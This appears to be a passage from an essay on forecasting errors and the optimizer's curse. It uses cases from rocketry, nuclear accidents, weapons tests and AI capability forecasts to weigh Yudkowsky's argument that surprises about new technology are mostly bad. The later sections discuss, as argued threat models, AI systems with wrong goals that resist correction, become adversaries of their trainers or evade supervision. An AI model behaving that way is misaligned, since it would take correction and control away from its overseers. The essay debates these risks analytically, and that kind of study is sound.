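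This pattern goes beyond the Shuttle. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, state that new rockets have failed significantly more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted. They say this is because assessments usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of its faults, while the first crew flies the vehicle with those faults still in it. This is good evidence that risk assessments of new machines tend to be too optimistic. Engineers can correct for this by starting from the record of earlier rockets, as Cross and Vesely do.

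NASA also has an example of a model that was too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5%. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and every crew that set out for the Moon came back. NASA's managers came to distrust such calculations, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that this resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the 1986 accident. The pessimistic Apollo estimate may therefore have made NASA more likely to underestimate risk later.

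The record of nuclear reactors is harder to interpret. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, quotes a Ukrainian minister who put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" two months before the Chernobyl accident.

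By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had accumulated roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate implies about 0.7 core-melt accidents in that time, but three famous ones had occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more at that rate was about 4%, which suggests that his estimate was too low.

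However, the result depends on how one counts. Some people count five melted cores instead of three accidents because three reactors melted at Fukushima, but a single tsunami caused all three of those meltdowns, so they weren't independent. Others leave out Chernobyl because the American study did not cover its Soviet design. That leaves two accidents over the same number of reactor-years, and the probability rises to about 16%. Including early and experimental reactors adds more meltdowns, such as the partial one at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, but it also means judging today's plants by prototypes. A count that ends just after an accident also exaggerates the rate. Reactors have run for about 6,000 more reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown, and including those years raises the chance of at least three accidents at Rasmussen's rate to about 9%. The record still suggests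 that the predictions were optimistic, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for the Shuttle managers' figure.

### Costs, schedules and benefits

Large construction projects provide far more cases. In 2002 the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues published data on 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28% after inflation. If forecasters had been equally likely to guess too high and too low, about half the projects would have come in under budget. In a later database of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, Flyvbjerg found that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

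The bias varies with the type of project and the quantity being forecast. In this database, solar farms exceed their budgets by about 1% on average, and nuclear power plants by 120%. In another of Flyvbjerg's studies, planners overestimated demand for new railways, which carried about half the expected passengers, but underestimated demand for roads, which carried about 9.5% more traffic than forecast.

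Flyvbjerg attributes much of the bias to honest optimism and to promoters who skew their figures to win approval. Critics, including the engineering scholar Peter Love, reply that his comparisons start from early estimates and so count later changes to a project's scope as forecasting errors. Both explanations limit how far the data apply to safety arguments. Promoters' budgets may be a poor guide to an independent physicist's calculation, but a better guide to one by a company that needs permission to run the process.

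### Two nuclear calculations

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, where Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more energy, and the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found good reasons to think this could not happen, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945 without igniting the air.

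Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full version of the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the test. A fire spreads only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at the relevant temperatures, so they assumed what they thought was the highest possible rate. They calculated how much energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, though by less than a factor of two under the most extreme assumptions. They concluded that there was no reasonable expectation of a spreading fire, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

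The United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers had calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it produced 15.

The fuel combined deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with two isotopes of lithium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. The designers had accounted for this, but they treated the remaining 60%, lithium-7, as nearly inert. A fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The break-up absorbs about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy, but the new tritium releases about 17.6 million when it fuses with deuterium. The extra neutrons also split uranium in the bomb's casing. In *Dark Sun*, Richard Rhodes's history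 of the hydrogen bomb, the physicist Harold Agnew recalls that Los Alamos had missed the lithium-7 reaction entirely.

Widening the ranges of the quantities already in the model would not have corrected this error. The calculation about the atmosphere was less exposed in one respect, because it was meant to set a limit on what could happen rather than give a best estimate. But as in the black-hole analysis, such a limit gave no protection against an overlooked reaction. One success and one failure cannot establish how often such calculations go wrong, but they show that able physicists could get one problem right and a closely related one badly wrong.

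Other tests in the same series missed their predicted yields in both directions. Castle Romeo, whose fuel was mostly lithium-7, gave 11 megatons against an original prediction of 4. This was largely the same mistake as Bravo's, so it hardly counts as separate evidence. Castle Koon, a design from a different laboratory, gave 0.11 megatons instead of about 1, a proportionally larger error than Bravo's. Koon's designers lost a device and suffered some embarrassment. Bravo's fallout, however, drifted over inhabited islands, and the people evacuated had already received dangerous doses of radiation. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

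Yields could therefore be higher or lower than predicted, but an unexpectedly large explosion did far more harm than an unexpectedly small one. But Bravo and Romeo also helped the weapons programme by showing that bombs could run on cheap lithium without much enrichment. Whether the surprise was bad depends on whose interests one counts, though few people would say that the savings on lithium outweighed the harm to the islanders.

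### Harms that did not come

Careful people have also overestimated danger. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the US National Institutes of Health issued strict containment rules. Half a century later, nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research.

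There are reasons to think that precaution explains only part of this good result. The authorities began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and use of the technique grew enormously without the feared outbreaks. Researchers also tested one fear directly by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The early model seems to have overestimated the danger of ordinary uses of recombinant DNA. This isn't evidence that deliberately engineered pathogens are safe, because the people at Asilomar were mainly worried about accidents in ordinary research.

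The "millennium bug" is a more ambiguous case. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that they might fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Sceptics observed that countries which had spent much less also had few problems, but those countries used some imported software that others had already repaired. If the experts meant that programs would fail unless someone repaired them, the lack of trouble after the repairs does not count as a failed prediction.

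A single outcome may not show that a forecast was wrong. In October 2005, researchers asked experts how likely it was that the H5N1 bird flu virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. It did not. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that this would surprise an expert who had said 70%, but would not make the forecast indefensible. The same would be true of an expert who had said 10% if a pandemic had come. Judging either expert requires many forecasts, and public warnings about H5N1 seldom included a probability that anyone could check.

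### Which cases people remember

Disasters are easier to find than pleasant surprises. Suppose 100 models of new processes turn out to be badly wrong, with half the outcomes better than predicted and half worse. If historians write about 80% of the bad surprises and 10% of the good ones, their books will contain 40 bad cases and 5 good ones. A reader would conclude that 89% of surprises are bad, when the true figure is 50%.

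Collections of famous errors can't show how often errors occur, even when every case is accurate. To show how calculations fail, Ord and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996 because of a leftover piece of code, and a bug that went unnoticed for nine years in a standard Java search routine. Nobody knows how many similar programs worked, so these examples can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The same paper cites audits that found errors in about 88% of real-world spreadsheets. This figure is more useful because the auditors also counted the spreadsheets without errors, but it doesn't show how many of the errors mattered.

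Even lists of very large events have uneven coverage. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about one every fifty years. The recorded rate of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. The recorded rate rises even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer, so the essay attributes much of the increase to better record-keeping. All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics, and none was the direct result of a new technology. Someone who knew only this list would probably fear new technology less than someone who had read about Bravo and Chernobyl, neither of which killed nearly enough people to be on the list.

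Selection can also hide danger. If the atmosphere had ignited in 1945, nobody would have survived to record it, so the absence of such cases from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. For smaller disasters, which leave survivors, the fairest evidence comes from samples that include both successes and failures. Flyvbjerg's projects and the early flights of new rockets come closest, and in both, outcomes tend to be worse than predicted. However, the project data mostly cover cost and time, and rocket engineers expect early failures and learn from them. Neither sample includes a process whose first failure would have been irreversible for everyone.

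## Why might mistakes about a new machine mostly be bad news?

New rockets have failed more often than risk assessments predicted, but that record alone isn't enough to show what to expect from a different kind of machine. To apply it to other machines, we need a reason to expect mistakes to lead mostly to bad outcomes, and we need to know which mistakes the reason applies to.

The best-known argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In 2023 the hosts of the podcast *Bankless* asked him what a good outcome would look like. According to the *Full Transcript* of the interview, he answered that he would have to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. He compared this to building a rocket for the first time. Nobody should be surprised if the builders get something wrong, but it would be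 surprising if their mistake made the rocket easier to steer and sent it twice as high on half the expected fuel. One of the hosts added that a mistake usually makes the rocket blow up.

Yudkowsky also compared AI developers to a team writing an operating system who have heard of computer security but doubt that it is very hard. He said they had effectively no chance of producing a secure system. An attacker needs only one gap, so the team would have to close every gap, which people rarely do by accident.

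He thinks good surprises are possible. In an online discussion in 2021, he called such a surprise a "positive model violation", or a miracle, and recommended preparing for one without knowing what form it would take. For example, he wanted a trustworthy team that could run large AI projects in private, because people would plausibly need one to take advantage of any good surprise.

A model violation is an event that shows your model was wrong, not just an unlikely event. In one reader's example, if you buy a lottery ticket and win a million dollars, you were lucky, but if you win without buying a ticket, you were mistaken about how lotteries work. The same reader added that our models of lotteries are fairly robust, while our models of AI and politics are presumably much weaker, so we should expect some violations of them, both good and bad. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to expect fewer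 good violations than bad ones.

### Errors in a finely tuned design

One reason comes from calculus. Suppose an engineer can adjust one setting, such as the ratio of fuel to oxygen in an engine. Let x be the distance between her setting and the best possible one, and let performance be f(x) = 1 − x². If she makes a small error e, the new performance is approximately

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + f′(x) × e + ½ × f″(x) × e²

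Here f′(x) is the slope of the performance curve and f″(x) is its curvature. At the best setting, the slope is zero, because otherwise she could improve performance by changing the setting. The middle term therefore vanishes, leaving only the curvature term, which can't be positive at a peak. Too much or too little fuel makes the engine perform worse.

If her errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average value of e² is 0.09. The curvature of 1 − x² is −2, so the expected loss is also 0.09. When performance depends on many settings in this way, the losses add up. With ten settings and errors of this size, the expected loss is 0.9, which is most of the machine's performance.

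The chance of performance falling below some minimum may matter more than average performance. Suppose the machine fails if its performance drops below 0.5, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of failure is then about 2% with one setting and about 85% with ten.

This result depends on the machine starting at its peak. Suppose the engineer starts at x = 0.5, where performance is 0.75. An error of 0.3 in one direction raises performance to 0.96, while the same error in the other direction lowers it to 0.36. The average is still 0.09 below where she started, but now half the errors improve performance. A machine that nobody has tuned yet may be in this position, so random changes should help it more often than they would a mature design.

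The engineer can also be wrong about how good the best possible design is. Suppose she predicts a performance of 1, and the true peak varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.5. The result will beat her prediction about 43% of the time with one imperfect setting, but only about 7% of the time with ten. Curvature makes bad surprises more common when tuning errors are large compared with errors about the peak. It gives no reason to think that people underestimate or overestimate the peak itself.

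An engineer who knows all this can subtract the expected loss from her prediction. Tuning errors will still make the machine perform worse, but on average they won't surprise her. The mathematics therefore implies bad surprises only for people who forecast as if they will carry out the plan perfectly. Risk assessments of new rockets nearly did this when they modelled a mature vehicle.

### Parts that all have to work

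Many machines have requirements that a part either meets or fails. If a machine needs 20 parts to be within tolerance, and each independently has a 95% chance of being so, the chance that all 20 are within tolerance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A good result in one part can't make up for a bad result in another. For example, a seal that fits better than necessary doesn't fix a cracked turbine blade.

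An engineer who looks at one part at a time sees a 95% chance that it works and may feel confident about the whole machine. If she multiplies the probabilities for all the parts, she will expect the machine to fail. She must also ask whether the parts fail independently. If the same defective batch of steel causes most of the failures, they will tend to happen together, and the chance that every part works could be as high as 95%. If the failures never overlap, that chance could be zero.

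Backups make the machine much more likely to work. If each of the 20 parts has a backup that fails independently, the chance that at least one part in a given pair works is 99.75%, and the chance that the whole machine works rises to about 95%.

Real rockets show how much engineers can achieve in this way. After SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1 in 2006, The Space Review, an online magazine, tallied each rocket family's first attempt to reach orbit and counted 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. The builders must have been wrong about many things, yet 52% of these first attempts succeeded. If a rocket has 1,000 essential parts that fail independently, that success rate requires each part to work about 99.93% of the time. However, the builders could test engines and other components on the ground, and later builders could learn from earlier failures.

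One critic of Yudkowsky accepted, for the sake of argument, that deploying a powerful AI safely is exactly as hard as launching a rocket with twice the thrust of any tested before. The critic then asked how much more the rocket would cost if it had to work the first time. An extra 10% would be manageable, but a doubling would be a problem. The question is useful because engineers can partly make up for the lack of tests with wider margins and more backups, though the extra spending helps most with failures they have thought of.

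An omitted factor can even reverse the effect of a design. Suppose engineers build a wall around a quiet area to keep out noise, and assume that sound travels at the same speed everywhere. But wind and temperature make its speed vary with height, which bends the sound waves. The wall can strengthen this bending and direct sound down into the area behind it, making some places noisier than before. Making the wall smoother or closer to its planned height would not help.

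The calculation about small errors near a peak doesn't cover a mistake like this. To conclude that large, unforeseen changes are usually harmful, we have to argue that few possible arrangements do what the designer wants. That is plausible for rockets, although counting possibilities is a contentious way to estimate probabilities.

### Whose mistake is it?

One can accept all this about rockets and still object that Yudkowsky is predicting the failure of a rocket that other people are building. A mistake in that prediction may be good news.

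Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that someone who judges the difficulty of a problem in advance has to think of possible solutions as well as obstacles. For example, she would be too pessimistic if she realised that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spacecraft, but not that someone could invent much better heat-resistant tiles. Byrnes doesn't think this kind of mistake is particularly unusual.

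A commenter who writes as Vaniver defended part of the argument, saying it would be unusual for builders to solve a problem by accident without noticing. For example, it would have been surprising if Thomas Edison had picked tungsten for his light bulb's filament with little thought, and in fact the change to tungsten took decades. Similarly, people develop heat-resistant tiles only after they have noticed the heat. So an outsider may overlook a solution, but the builders still have to recognise the problem and work on it before the launch.

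Byrnes replied that this doesn't rescue the analogy, because Yudkowsky was talking about how hard the whole problem is and whether anyone is likely to solve it. Vaniver largely agreed. In his reconstruction of the argument, the problem is harder than people think if Yudkowsky is right, which is normal, and easier if he is wrong, which is rare. The weakness is that "people" covers both the builders, who often underestimate difficulty, and outside observers, who often overestimate it. Vaniver also wanted Yudkowsky to say which kind of expertise counts, since AI companies have a lot of experience in making systems capable, but that may not make them experts in getting systems to do what people want.

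Quintin Pope develops the same objection in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope, an AI researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, contrasts an engineer who gives reasons why a rocket will work with an outside commentator who gives reasons why it won't. Learning that the engineer is wrong about something should make us think the rocket is less likely to work, while learning that the commentator is wrong about how rockets work should make us think it is more likely to. Pope compares Yudkowsky to the commentator, so evidence that Yudkowsky is mistaken should on average make him more hopeful.

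Pope could imagine one exception. Suppose Yudkowsky had put the chance of survival at one in a million before considering any particular evidence, and his arguments had then raised it to one in 10,000. If those arguments turned out to be flawed, he should become more pessimistic again, because doubt about an argument pulls an estimate back towards the one held before it. Pope sees no sign that Yudkowsky reasons this way, since most of Yudkowsky's specific arguments point towards danger.

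A simple model shows what each side gets right. Suppose we can measure the difficulty of making an AI safe on a numerical scale, and its builders can handle any difficulty below 5. A pessimist's best estimate of the difficulty is 8, with a standard deviation of 2. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, she should give the builders a 7% chance of success. She then learns that her reasoning contains an error, but not whether it made her estimate too high or too low, so she doubles her standard deviation to 4. She should now give them a 23% chance.

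In this example, Pope is right that the discovery should make the pessimist more hopeful. Yudkowsky is also right that most of the ways she could be wrong wouldn't save the builders, because the difficulty still exceeds 5 in 77% of cases. An optimist whose best estimate is 2 should become less hopeful, because doubling her standard deviation from 2 to 4 raises her estimate of the chance of failure from 7% to 23%.

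Yudkowsky's best reply is that the gap between the difficulty and the builders' abilities is much wider than this. If the pessimist's best estimate of the difficulty is 20, doubling her standard deviation to 4 still gives the builders only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of succeeding. But then her pessimism comes from her reasons for thinking the gap is so wide, and she can't get those reasons from the fact that rockets tend to explode.

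How far a forecaster should widen her range depends partly on how accurate her earlier forecasts were. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* criticised Yudkowsky on the grounds that others around him had "predicted the rocket's trajectory pretty precisely" and had cited those predictions when they disagreed with him. One reader objected that nobody had really met that standard, but agreed that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had come closer than Yudkowsky. Even on this reader's account, Christiano had the better record and held a different view of the problem, which gives a pessimist some reason to widen her range.

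### Is machine learning like rocketry?

Pope also thinks the rocket is a poor model for AI. Engineers assemble a rocket from parts with specified functions, whereas a modern AI system is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network does well at its tasks.

Neural networks tolerate changes that would destroy a rocket. Engineers can't double the size of a rocket's fuel tanks, or swap one for a stabilising fin, and expect it to fly. Researchers can swap two nearby layers of a network and lose little performance. They can train copies of a network on different tasks, record how the weights of each copy changed, and add those changes together to get one network that is good at several tasks. They can also double the size of the network or the amount of training data without adjusting anything else, and the network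 usually still works.

Pope's examples suggest that the peak is broader than the earlier calculation assumed. If performance is 1 − 0.1x² instead of 1 − x², the same errors lower it by an average of only 0.009 per setting, or 0.09 for ten imperfect settings. The effect is still negative, but it might be too small to matter.

One reader replied that Yudkowsky's analogy was about whether an AI has the right goals, while Pope's examples are about what it can do. Doubling the thrust in a planned manoeuvre might leave the rocket undamaged but send it past the Moon. This reply to Pope is the strongest, because a design can be robust by one measure and fragile by another. Researchers can quickly check whether swapping two layers has made a network worse at predicting text, but it is much harder to check whether a change has affected how the network would behave with more power and less supervision.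 Pope's examples therefore weaken the comparison with rockets, but they don't show that errors about an AI's goals are harmless.

Pope also argues that small errors do less damage in training an AI to have good values than in computer security. In security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers look for the gap and use it. He thinks AI training usually has no intelligent opponent looking for flaws in the method, so a method that succeeds 99% of the time would be close to a full solution.

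In the discussion below Pope's post, a critic argued that the trained system might itself become the adversary. Pope agreed that developers would need to think like security experts if they had already created a misaligned AI, but said that the training process is not an adversary. They disagree about how precisely developers must specify what they want. The critic thinks most training objectives would produce a system with the wrong goals, while Pope thinks methods that build on large amounts of human data make success much easier. Training resembles the 20-part machine if the critic is right, and the broad peak if Pope is right.

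### Picking the option that looks best

Disappointment can also arise when every estimate is unbiased and nobody has made a tuning mistake. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens because people choose the option with the best estimate.

Suppose an engineer compares three designs, each with a true value of zero. The errors in her estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so any one estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But she picks the design with the highest estimate, which is probably too high. On average, that estimate is 0.85 above the design's true value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 designs, this gap is about two standard deviations.

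| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the one chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

The engineer's choice among the designs does no harm here, because they are all equally good. The danger comes when she uses the same estimate to decide whether to build anything at all. Suppose a design is worth building only if its value is above 0.5. A single worthless design has a 31% chance of appearing to pass. If she evaluates three such designs and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that chance rises to 67%.

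The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in one of their simulations. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When they are two apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05. The figure of 0.85 for equal options was correct, and so was the original paper's general conclusion.

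Developers of a powerful new process might compare several designs and build the one with the lowest estimated risk, or keep adjusting a safety model until its result looks acceptable. In either case, their final estimate will probably be too optimistic, even if they are honest.

The optimizer's curse also affects people who select for bad news. A researcher who examines 30 equally dangerous scenarios and publicises the one with the highest estimated risk will exaggerate its danger by about two standard deviations, which leads to good surprises. Builders usually select for good news, since they want a design that works, so the curse leads them to bad surprises.

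### How to correct for the curse

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose the true values of designs of this kind follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The engineer's estimate V equals the true value plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives an average of m and V in which each is weighted by its precision, or one divided by its variance:

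Expected true value = (m/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

This simplifies to

Expected true value = m + w × (V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves the estimate towards the average of the group. The fraction w lies between 0 and 1. If the estimates are very accurate, σ² is small, w is close to 1 and the engineer can expect a result close to V. If they are very noisy, w is close to 0 and she should expect a result close to the group average, whatever the value of V.

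Suppose m is 0 and both variances are 1, so w is 1/2. When she evaluates three designs and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that estimate averages about 1.20, but the design's true value averages only 0.60. Halving the estimate gives the right figure. She doesn't need a further correction for having picked the best of three, because the halved estimate is already her expected value given everything she has observed, including the estimates she used to choose.

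Shrinkage can also change which design she should choose, because noisier estimates shrink more, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Suppose designs of a certain kind have an average value of 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Design A has an estimated value of 10, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 4. Design B has an estimated value of 8, and its error has a standard deviation of 1. For A, w is 4/20, and the corrected estimate is 6. For B, w is 4/5, and the corrected estimate is 7.4. She should therefore choose B, even though A's uncorrected estimate is higher.

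If unfamiliar designs are as good on average as familiar ones but an engineer's estimates of them are noisier, she should discount an impressive estimate more when the design is unfamiliar. This favours familiar designs even if she doesn't mind risk and cares only about expected value.

She needs values for m, τ² and σ² to apply the formula. One approach is a hierarchical model, which treats the options as members of one group and uses data on all of them to estimate the group's average and spread. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says its author also co-wrote a paper using this kind of analysis, published a year after Smith and Winkler's. Other researchers had cited the co-written paper only three times in 20 years.

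### When nobody can measure the noise

Without tests of the finished machine, the engineer may be unable to tell how much of the spread in her estimates reflects real differences between designs. Suppose she has estimated the value of many designs, and the estimates have a variance of 4. That variance is the sum of τ², the true variance between designs, and σ², the variance of her errors. The same estimates could come from designs that vary a lot (τ² = 3, σ² = 1) or from designs that are fairly similar (τ² = 1, σ² = 3).

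If a design's estimate is 4 points above the average, she should expect its true value to be 3 points above average in the first case and only 1 point above in the second. She could tell the cases apart by building some of the designs and comparing the results with her estimates, but not if the process is too dangerous to try.

She could ask several independent teams to estimate the value of each design and use the spread of their answers to estimate each team's random error. But the spread would not reveal an omission common to all their models, so she might still underestimate σ² and apply too little shrinkage. A reader of Birge's review of the speed of light might have made the same mistake in 1942.

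If she doesn't know σ, she could also assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose m is 0, τ is 1, and she thinks the standard deviation of her errors is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If a design has an estimated value of 2, Bayes' rule gives it an expected true value of about 0.62. If the estimate is 6, the expected true value is only about 0.23, because an estimate that high would be extraordinary if her errors were small and is therefore strong evidence that they are large. The expected true value falls as the estimate rises from about 2.3 to about 5, then rises again so slowly that it is only about 0.77 at an estimate of 20.

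This is a precise version of the warning that something looks too good to be true, but the figures depend on her prior. If she had been almost certain that her errors were small, an estimate of 2 would have shrunk only to about 1. Bayesian corrections are sensitive to such choices, especially when people have selected the estimates for being high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2025) presents a method that performed well in simulations even when its assumptions about sampling and selection were false. But researchers running a simulation can check the correction against the true values, which the engineer can't do with an untested machine.

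If her estimate is so unreliable that w is practically zero, the formula gives roughly m, the average value for designs of this kind. She should then expect failure if most similar designs have failed and success if most have worked, whatever her own analysis suggested. To find that average for a machine that is the first of its kind, she has to choose a reference class, as she would for the outside view.

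## Have surprises about AI systems been mostly good or mostly bad?

Yudkowsky's rocket was an analogy for AI, so AI forecasts are the obvious test of his claim that surprises are mostly bad. Forecasters have written down many predictions about how capable AI systems would become, but very few about how safely the systems would behave.

### Forecasts of capability

Most of the capability forecasts were too low. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train an AI as capable as a person, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up, but her date now looks about twenty years too late. That is still a judgement, because the event she forecast hasn't happened.

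Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament that included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Language models later did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than participants had expected, and the superforecasters were furthest off.

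In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how well the best AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that 33% meant solving 5 of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, though the experts' forecasts were still much too low.

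Another of the institute's surveys asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were 3 to 3.5 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). AI had already reached 3 hours in April, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take years.

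Other forecasts were close or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people, most of them early in their careers, made in a survey by AI Digest. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%) and too high on a coding test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

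| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | News for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Bad, because there is less time to prepare |
| Todd: very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Bad, for the same reason |
| AI Digest's survey: cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Bad, because attackers can use the skill |
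| AI Digest's survey: coding test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly good |
| AI Digest's survey: Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Bad, if public concern leads to precautions |
| AI 2027: pace of progress | 100% | 65–75% | Good, because there is more time |

The bad news in this table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors share causes. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd blames much of his error on expecting it to slow part of the way back to the earlier trend. If other forecasters did the same, a dozen low forecasts are closer to one surprise than to twelve.

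OpenAI rates how far its models could contribute to various kinds of serious harm, and AI Digest's survey asked whether three of these ratings would rise during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, the chance of this was about 12%. If improvements in the models tended to raise the ratings together, the chance could be as high as 30%. So this is only slight evidence that the forecasters were too hopeful. But they were not complacent, since three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

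### Is faster progress good or bad news?

For a company that sells AI, a model that does better than expected is good news. Judged by its builders' goals, AI has been like a rocket that flew higher than planned, which is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky said we should not expect. His defenders can answer that he was talking about controlling AI. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, building one sooner leaves less time to learn how.

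Fast AI progress is bad news for safety only if it helps safety research much less than it helps everything else. Suppose dangerous systems were due in 15 years and safety researchers needed 10 years to prepare, leaving 5 to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed and safety research doesn't speed up at all, the systems arrive in 7.5 years and the researchers are 2.5 years late. If safety research also doubles in speed, the researchers are ready in 5 years, with 2.5 to spare. They are ready just in time if safety research speeds up by a third.

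People disagree about how much AI is now speeding up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to provide a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outsiders can't check METR's result, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying this evidence would help competitors.

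Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI has fallen short of expectations in real work. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks and forecasts imply, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, which plausibly explains the gap. But real use has not lagged by every measure. The forecasters in AI Digest's survey expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $30 billion.

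### Systems that do as they are told

The good surprise optimists cite most often is that language models follow instructions better than early theory suggested. Much of that theory is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argued that nobody has a general method for giving an AI the goals its developers choose, and that a capable AI will tend to resist correction.

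The spring 2026 reassessment of his list compared it with the systems that companies had since built. The reviewer agreed with most of the points, but concluded that four years of progress had better matched the views of Paul Christiano, who had published a partial rebuttal a week after the list appeared. Christiano had expected companies to train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and the first big gains in science to come from people working alongside such systems. The reviewer also noted that people can redirect current AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) halfway through a job, and that the agents don't try to prevent it.

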